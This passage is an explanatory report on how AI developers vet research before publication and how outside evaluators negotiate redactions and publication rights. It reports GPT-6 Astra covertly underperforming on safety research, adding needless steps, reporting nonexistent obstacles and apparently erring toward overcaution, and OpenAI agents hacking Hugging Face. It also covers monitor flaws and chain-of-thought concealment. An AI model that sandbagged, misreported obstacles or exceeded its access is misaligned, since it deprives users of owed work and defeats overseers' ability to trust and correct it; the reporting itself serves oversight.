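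Authors could also ask colleagues for comments, and Gebru sent her draft to more than 30. Authors then submitted the paper for approval. Dean wrote that every paper meant for outside publication needed this approval and reviewers required two weeks. Staff don't seem to have followed the two-week requirement strictly. According to Vice, a letter from an employee group cited internal data showing that most reviews took place right before the deadline and 41% after it.

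Company reviewers from several departments might read the paper, each with different concerns. The table shows what they can look for and what they might demand.

| Subject | What the reviewer looks for | What the reviewer may demand |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Training methods, unreleased products and other information that rivals could use | Cut the passage, or wait until the information has lost its value |
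| Security | Details that would help someone attack a system | Leave out the details, or wait until engineers have fixed the flaw |
| Privacy | Data about identifiable people | Remove or mask the data |
| Law | Statements that a regulator or an opponent in court could quote against the company | Delete or reword the statements |
| Scientific quality | Errors and missing literature | Correct the paper, add references or withdraw it |
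| Reputation | Criticism of the company's products, or of a rival's | Soften the tone, remove product names or withdraw the paper |

Few papers go through every check. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote in 2020 that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

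In a paper from that year, Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors found that a language model can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before the paper appeared in December. The draft explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed this explanation after the company's reviews, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters.

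In February 2021, Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues describing the changes Google's lawyers had made to the paper. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, reported that the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". The lawyers had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology, the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content, and the words "breach" and "sensitive". Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately.

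Google's explanation is reasonable for "breach", which can have a specific legal meaning when personal data is involved, but less convincing for "concerns", an ordinary word for an author's opinion. The paper kept its central result, so other researchers could still build on it, but the edits made its authors seem less worried than they were.

An author who disagrees with a reviewer has few options. Neither Gebru nor Dean mentioned a formal appeal in their emails. Authors can negotiate, as Carlini's group did, or complain to a senior manager, but in Gebru's case Dean and another senior manager had made the decision. Co-authors outside the company are in a stronger position because they can publish without the employees' names. The employees then lose credit for their work, and readers cannot tell that people inside the company share the concerns in the paper.

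### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a round of review for papers on subjects it considered sensitive. Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June, and eight current and former employees said it came on top of the standard check for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

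The list covered dozens of topics. Some involved technology that can intrude on or discriminate against people, such as face analysis, sentiment analysis and categorising people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others were politically or commercially sensitive, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, Covid-19, religion, insurance, telecoms and self-driving vehicles. The list also included content recommendation systems and studies of bias in Google's own services.

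Researchers have good reason to consult a lawyer before collecting pictures of faces, since the people pictured have rights. But a study of bias in a Google service mainly threatens Google. The policy required the same procedure for both, with the public relations team involved, so researchers had reason to suspect that it protected the company's image as well as the public.

Reuters found that Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One was Carlini's, and another dealt with recommendation systems, which services such as YouTube use to choose what people see. Shortly before publication of the second paper, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean they should hide from "the real challenges". The draft had mentioned YouTube, and one of the researchers later told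 reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products".

The edits also replaced a warning with something closer to a recommendation. The draft included concerns that recommendation technology can promote disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content, and lead to political polarisation. The published version says instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Both statements can be true, because the effect depends on how a company designs its system. The published version also omitted credit to Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not determine.

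The third paper, on AI for understanding a foreign language, got a lighter edit. Reviewers asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes made by Google Translate. The published version says that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations". An attentive reader can still infer that the inaccurate translations came from Google Translate.

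Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of potential harms. Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team with Gebru, said that blocking appropriate research for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

Google declined to comment on the story, but Dean had defended the company's record earlier that month, saying that it supported scholarship on AI ethics and had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. He also said that Google was improving its review process, because too many checks can become cumbersome. It is unclear how many of Google's papers its reviewers had softened. The three known cases are few compared with 200 papers, but Reuters could count only the cases its sources told it about.

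### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several others. The paper was about the risks of large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. The draft discussed the financial cost and environmental impact of training these models, and the biased text in training data too large for anyone to document. It also discussed how the models divert research effort from other approaches and how easily their fluent text can mislead people.

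The authors submitted the draft for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval a day later, according to Vice. In November, Gebru's manager's manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. She asked who had objected, what exactly was wrong, and whether she could change the paper. Google eventually let her manager read a "privileged and confidential" document to her but would not tell her who had contributed to it. Gebru wrote a detailed response to the criticisms, but by her account Google ignored it and repeated the order.

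Gebru then told Google that she would leave unless it met certain conditions, including that it identify everyone Dean and the other senior manager had consulted. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper: the authors had allowed one day for review instead of two weeks, and they had ignored relevant research. He wrote that the draft discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later work that made them much more efficient, and raised concerns about bias without covering recent ways to reduce it. He said Google wanted its internal review to rival that of peer-reviewed journals.

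If the employees' figures are right, the complaint about timing is weak, because late reviews were common and someone at Google had approved this paper before the authors submitted it to a conference. The scientific complaint is stronger. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and to ignore more accurate statistics. He was apparently referring to a 2019 estimate, cited in the draft, that training one language model with an automated design method would emit as much carbon dioxide as five average American cars over their lifetimes. Gebru defended the citation. Bender said she was open to adding references to the draft, which already had 128. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention some work on smaller models and on measuring bias.

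Even if Dean was right about the figure, the authors could have corrected it in a revision. Gebru asked for that chance, and the conference would have reviewed the paper as well. Dean's comparison with journals is weak. Journals often keep reviewers anonymous, but they normally send authors the written criticisms, and the editor's employer doesn't usually sell the product that the paper criticises. This doesn't prove that Google rejected the paper to protect its business. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

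The paper appeared online in January 2021 without a Google affiliation and listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author. Mitchell said through a lawyer that her real name had been removed because of a company order. Google fired her in February for moving files outside the company. She said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and management promised changes. Dean told staff in February that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. The company was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani said Google needed to accept the discomfort of self-critical research. Clearer rules would help authors know what to expect,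 but the announced changes did not let them appeal to anyone independent.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made AI research far more commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged company, Google DeepMind, had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026).

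An embargo is easiest to justify for a new technique, since it gives Google a head start and delays other researchers' access by half a year. But the scientists also described restrictions on papers that had no technique to protect. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that the company had in some cases blocked papers on the vulnerabilities of other AI systems because it did not want to seem "hostile".

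Google might block a paper about a competitor's flaws because the competitor could respond by criticizing Google's own weaknesses. If every developer reasoned this way, none would criticize the others, and the public would lose some of the best-qualified critics of each model.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. According to ITdaily, it acknowledged that the policy had changed, so it is well established that the rules are stricter. The reasons for blocking particular papers are less certain, because the accounts of them come from anonymous scientists, some of whom may have been annoyed that their own work was delayed.

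None of these reports mentions separate treatment for safety research. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards is safety research by most definitions, but it could also make Gemini look bad or a rival look vulnerable. So a safety researcher at DeepMind could not assume that the rules were meant only for colleagues who build products.

One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer" for a researcher, and some former staff said the restrictions had led them to leave. Data on departures fit this account but don't prove it. Nolan reported that, according to the data company Zeki, in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the fall coincided with the tighter publication rules.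 Current and former staff also cited rivals' cash offers, low morale and shares in companies about to go public.

A wish to publish probably doesn't explain most departures from DeepMind. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all of which also review papers before publication.

### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI has not published its review policy, but Miles Brundage, who helped write it, described its effects in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* (October 2024). He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, most recently advising its leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. He explained that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its outputs from so many angles,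 that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He wrote that he had helped with several versions of OpenAI's policies and that some constraints on publishing are reasonable in industry, but that for him they had "become too much".

Brundage's account is persuasive because he wasn't hostile to the company. In the same post, he called his position essentially his dream job and encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. He complained about the accumulated burden of review, which can stop research without anyone rejecting a paper. He did not say that OpenAI had suppressed a particular finding. His other reasons for leaving included wanting to be less biased and to work on issues that affect the whole industry.

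Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the open letter on the right to warn, had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also described the growing influence of the company's communications staff. He suspected that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for the consequences.

In late 2025 Wired reported a similar dispute over economic research. Landymore's *Closed Book* recounts that, according to Wired's four sources, at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit, frustrated that the company had become more guarded about research showing that AI could harm the economy. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, complained in a parting message to colleagues that the team was being pulled towards acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI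 Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the team's work covers both emerging benefits and possible disruptions.

Research on jobs creates much the same conflict of interest as safety research in the usual sense. A forecast of mass unemployment could provoke regulation, as could evidence that a model evades its monitors. OpenAI's answer describes what the team studies but does not establish that the team is free to publish everything it finds.

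Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had long published much of its work. In 2025 Meta began to require an additional review of FAIR's research before publication, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some employees thought the rules limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly over the rules and partly over the appointment of another chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both the complaint and the reply could be true, since a company can delay a paper or demand changes without preventing its publication.

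Anthropic says it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and weighs the expected benefit for safety against the risk that a paper will help people build more powerful models. Difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information. Anthropic has declined to discuss in detail what it considers safe to publish, saying that doing so would be irresponsible.

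The reason is plausible for some details, since a list of dangerous subjects could point people towards them, but it doesn't obviously apply to the procedure. Anthropic could say who sits on the review, how long it takes, whether authors can appeal and how often it stops a paper, without describing any hazard. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether Anthropic treats safety papers that embarrass it the same way as those that flatter it.

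### How review can bias the published record

Review can give readers a false impression even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 studies, half favourable to its models and half unfavourable. Reviewers approve 95% of the favourable studies and 60% of the unfavourable ones. On average, the company publishes 47.5 favourable studies and 30 unfavourable ones, so about 61% of its published studies are favourable. Someone who read them all would overestimate how well the models do.

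The size of the bias depends on the ratio between the two approval rates, not on how much the company publishes. If reviewers approved only 9.5% of favourable studies and 6% of unfavourable ones, the company would publish about eight papers instead of 78, but the favourable share would still be 61%. The number of papers a company publishes therefore doesn't show whether its record is biased.

Reviewers who apply the same rules to every paper may unintentionally block more of those that are unfavourable to the developer, because these are more likely to describe a security flaw or raise a legal question. Readers would then get too favourable a picture, as they do when a drug company publishes its successful trials and shelves the failures.

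Approval rates capture only part of the problem, because a company can also discourage researchers from starting a study or reword the papers it approves. The table shows the example with each of these effects added separately.

| What happens | Published studies that look favourable | Published studies that look unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve everything | 50 | 50 | 50% |
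| Reviewers approve 95% of favourable and 60% of unfavourable studies | 47.5 | 30 | 61% |
| The same approval rates, but researchers never start 10 of the unfavourable studies | 47.5 | 24 | 66% |
| The same approval rates, but edits make 10 unfavourable studies look favourable | 57.5 | 20 | 74% |

Rewording has the largest effect here because it raises the favourable count and lowers the unfavourable one. Google made roughly this kind of edit to the paper on recommendation systems. Few edits go that far, though, and swapping "dangers" for "risks" would not mislead an expert reader.

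Suppose the company instead approves every study but holds unfavourable ones back for six months. If it finishes 100 studies evenly over its first year, half of them favourable, readers at the end of that year will have seen all 50 favourable studies but only 25 unfavourable ones, so 67% of the published studies will be favourable. The numbers even out later, but unfavourable studies still appear six months late. Because developers replace their models often, those studies may describe models that few people still use.

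These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. A developer could publish yearly totals of the papers its researchers submitted and of those it approved, delayed and rejected, with separate totals for favourable and unfavourable results. This would reveal no secrets, but somebody would have to judge which results were unfavourable, and the totals would leave out studies that researchers were too discouraged to start.

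Counts of published papers cannot show how developers review papers before publication. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, and counted a paper if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked at the company. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the human feedback used to train models, 19 about understanding models' internal workings, 10 about making models robust to unusual inputs and 9 about safety evaluations.

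Only one paper involved deliberately creating a model with a fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it. None dealt with limiting the harm from a model that may not be acting as its developer intends. The companies may have done little of this research, so the gap does not show that reviewers held papers back, although unfavourable results on these subjects could be especially embarrassing. Companies also have a commercial reason to study training on human feedback, because it makes chatbots more useful to customers.

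Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that leaving unpublished work out of their count could be a significant limitation. They listed reasons why a company might not publish, including commercial advantage, national security and the tedium of writing a paper. Their count did not separate favourable results from unfavourable ones. The count is now a historical baseline, because the companies have published a good deal about misbehaving models since 2024.

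### Unfavourable findings that developers have published

Developers sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their own models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes did worse work on safety research than on other research and did not tell the user.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed Chinese summary of the report, staff noticed on 20 August that Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model.

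OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks that used technically identical code. The researchers changed the names, comments and documentation so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model showed almost no difference.

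Some of the details reflect badly on OpenAI's methods. The gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in that stage scored quietly withholding help higher than openly refusing or finishing the task. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the behaviour, and the company said it had not found the exact cause.

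The gap fell to 0.75 points when the researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra's chain of thought expressed even brief ethical doubt. OpenAI thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation for the gap. It found no sign that the model was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

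Kokotajlo called the finding terrifying if true, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, took it as a sign that developers should back off. thezvi quoted both in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, but praised OpenAI for sharing its reports on misbehaving models even when they "look extremely terrible". OpenAI's decision to publish the finding shows that its reviewers don't block everything embarrassing. OpenAI took about eleven weeks to publish after first noticing the problem, less than half the length of DeepMind's embargo.

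OpenAI may have had less to lose from publishing the report than it seems, because people outside the company were already using Astra. In September, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had complained of a similar problem, saying that the model put subtle mistakes into work for the institute but not into work for an arts charity. Outsiders might eventually have established the pattern themselves, but they could not have measured how it developed during training or searched the logs of OpenAI's own staff, so they still learned much from the report that they could not have discovered.

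An earlier publication is better evidence on this point because it concerned a model that outsiders could not use. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's existing tests had missed in a model built for long-running tasks, which it had tried out internally on a small scale. OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use. OpenAI gave the unfavourable finding a favourable interpretation, but because it published the finding, readers can reject that interpretation.

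Developers have also published criticism of each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and released the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported the results beside those of four of its own models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models and warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters. DeepMind's scientists said their company had held back this kind of work for fear of seeming hostile. Because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the exchange in advance, neither could easily treat the other's results as an attack.

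These publications show that unfavourable safety findings can pass review, even when they concern a company's most important product, but they don't show how many fail to pass. In the invented example, someone defending the company's openness could cite the 30 unfavourable studies it published, even though another 20 went unpublished.

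## What may outside evaluators publish?

Outside evaluators give the developer some control over what they publish in exchange for access to models and documents that the public cannot see. The access agreement sets these restrictions, since evaluators do not work for the developer and have no employment contract with it.

For the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used AI and how they monitored it. METR needed this because it was studying the danger from AI agents working inside the companies, which outsiders cannot observe. The companies could then cite an assessment they had not written themselves.

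The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of how a company trains its model could help a rival copy it, but an evaluator may need them to judge whether the model has learned to hide its reasoning. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### How a developer can control a report

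An approval right lets the developer stop the evaluator from publishing a report. A redaction right lets the developer remove particular information while the evaluator publishes the rest. With a right to comment, the developer can criticise a draft, but the evaluator decides whether to change it. Advance notice only lets the developer read the report before publication.

Suppose an evaluator's draft contains this invented sentence: "Any engineer can switch off the monitoring of AI agents, and eleven did so in June."

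| Developer's right | What the developer can do about the sentence | What readers may see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Block the report until the evaluator drops the sentence | No report, or a report without the sentence |
| Redaction of confidential information | Remove the number, or the whole sentence if it counts as confidential | A marked gap, or no sign that anything is missing |
| Comment | Argue that the sentence is wrong or unfair | The sentence, perhaps with a correction |
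| Advance notice | Prepare a reply, or fix the problem before publication | The sentence, perhaps with the company's reply |

A developer's right to redact confidential information can amount to a right to approve publication if the agreement defines that information broadly enough. Reuters saw a contract that bars evaluators from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. The excerpts OpenAI has published define confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product. An evaluator bound by both terms would need consent to publish almost anything it found.

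It also matters whether the evaluator may disclose that the developer removed something. Readers who know that the evidence for a claim is missing can give the claim less weight. If the agreement forbids the evaluator to mention the removal, readers will assume that they have seen all the evidence.

Some agreements let the developer withdraw from the assessment before publication. A company that dislikes the findings can withdraw to block their publication, and if the evaluator must keep the withdrawal secret, the public never learns that the company took part.

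### METR's agreements up to the summer of 2026

METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had tried out informal evaluation procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which gave it some non-public access and free computing credits. It wanted formal arrangements and commitments on access but did not yet have any.

Some of METR's later agreements with AI developers required it to submit evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left some material out. Sato, a METR employee, listed the omissions on LessWrong: details of an "assurance checklist" (a set of assumptions about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

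More is known about the terms behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued in its report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2025, it gave a small team at METR a full draft, along with the redactions it planned for the public version. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing confidential information.

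METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any removal concerned a point on which METR disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had cut technical details about its training data and methods, the differences between its models and the status of its research, and had marked each cut in the text. METR found this reasonable but recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

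Anthropic also had some control over METR's review, which it checked before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. METR understood informally that the check was meant to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist, and one of those answers had been wrong or at least too confident. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Pressure of this kind might have taught the model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR described the episode in an appendix.

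The absence of edits is only weak evidence of METR's independence, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A review that METR published in May 2026 is a better test. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion about risk only because of later evidence. It published this review alongside an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see the original criticism.

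A company can also omit evidence from its report, which leaves no redaction for an evaluator to assess. For a review of another Anthropic report in March 2026, METR received five passages that were missing from the public version. In May there were no such passages to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's argument still relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

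The four developers in the pilot of February and March 2026 had less power over the text. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. No company could veto the public report. METR sent each company a draft as notice a week before publication, although it made some minor corrections and additions in response to comments.

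Companies taking part in METR's report could withdraw silently at any time before they approved non-public information for it. METR named four companies that took part, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and then withdrew. Participants could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It wrote that the companies had removed, without any note in the text, a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

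METR was unusually frank about its need for the companies' goodwill. It wrote that maintaining "strong working relationships" had affected the design of the pilot, including the option of silent withdrawal, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

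METR stood by its conclusions, and an evaluator should normally leave out claims it cannot defend. But an evaluator may be unable to defend a claim only because the company has not supplied enough evidence. Avoiding comparisons has a more obvious drawback, since a regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, so they cannot make up for these omissions in conversation. They may mention a specific result, such as one company's model outperforming another's, but should avoid sweeping remarks about which companies are close to a capability, except in official communications. When METR tests an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer made it, and even among themselves they call it by an animal codename. This caution probably makes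 developers more willing to share secrets, but it also makes METR unlikely to disclose information removed from its reports in any other way.

Developers have little direct financial influence over METR. It relies on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses significant free access to the companies' models.

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose these redactions.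 OpenAI had good reason to keep a detailed guide to evading its monitors secret, at least until it had fixed the flaws, but that does not explain why the evaluators could not disclose on their own that something had been removed.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. Embedded evaluators would see much more than visiting ones, so the companies and the evaluators both had more reason to care who controlled the reports.

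That month, evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A developer can retaliate against an outside evaluator by ending its access or hiring a less critical one.

OpenAI's position sounded similar. The company said that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and that evaluators should control their findings. It added that developers must be able to protect sensitive information. The two sides could therefore agree that evaluators should be independent and still disagree about what to redact.

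The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how anyone should conduct it, according to Reuters. Developers and evaluators had to negotiate the terms privately, including what evaluators could publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' sources. One source said the negotiators had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban would protect secrets without affecting what a report could contain. Observers might do more harm, because an employee may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

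Both companies disputed parts of Reuters' report that they had sought strict editorial control. Anthropic said it required new evaluators to get its approval while they learned how its models worked and established a relationship with the company. This could keep an inexperienced evaluator from revealing a secret by accident, but it would give the least protection to an evaluator whose first report is highly critical.

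OpenAI said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is hard to reconcile with the terms of the monitoring review that summer, unless OpenAI had since changed its practice or did not consider the redactions in that review major.

One source told Reuters that Anthropic's position in the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

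### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, as Reuters reported on the announcement. The table gives the terms of each.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redactions | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | No separate right to contest them announced | SecureBio |
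| Second | More information | Without approval | Anthropic can require them, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Without approval | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA. METR may publicly describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level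 access*.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Model architecture, user data and legal material are excluded, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The article also lists conditions for evaluators' independence, including holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it.

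The exception for architecture is narrow but could matter a great deal. The dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about a kind of design that would make a model's chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might have to assess the risk without seeing the design. METR could warn the public that it lacked this information, which would be useful, but much less so than an assessment.

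Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot tell them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. But METR has more freedom to publish, because American bank examiners generally have to keep their findings about a particular bank confidential.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A careless sentence could help someone build a weapon, so Anthropic has good reason to check the review. A right to redact dangerous details would be enough for that, but an approval right also lets Anthropic block criticism that contains no such details. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

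Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face and others were also at an early stage in October.

### Redactions in the Hugging Face report

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and published a 91-page report on 26 August 2026. OpenAI redacted non-public information, but Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text explicitly notes it.

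OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and METR and Redwood told readers that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They were in a stronger position than Carlini, because Google could refuse to publish his paper when its lawyers demanded softer wording. But METR and Redwood acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their drafting, editing and redaction.

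The report's scope probably limited what readers could learn more than the redactions did. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that OpenAI dictated the terms and restricted the investigation to the single week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been hacking other systems over two months. The report itself gives a period somewhat longer than a week, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

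Readers can therefore judge the findings about the attack fairly well, because the report describes the agents' behaviour in detail and its authors vouched for what remained after redaction. They know much less about the earlier weeks. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. A statement about redactions cannot supply the missing detail, because it concerns only information that the evaluators received.

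### Redactions in the assessment of AI research at Anthropic

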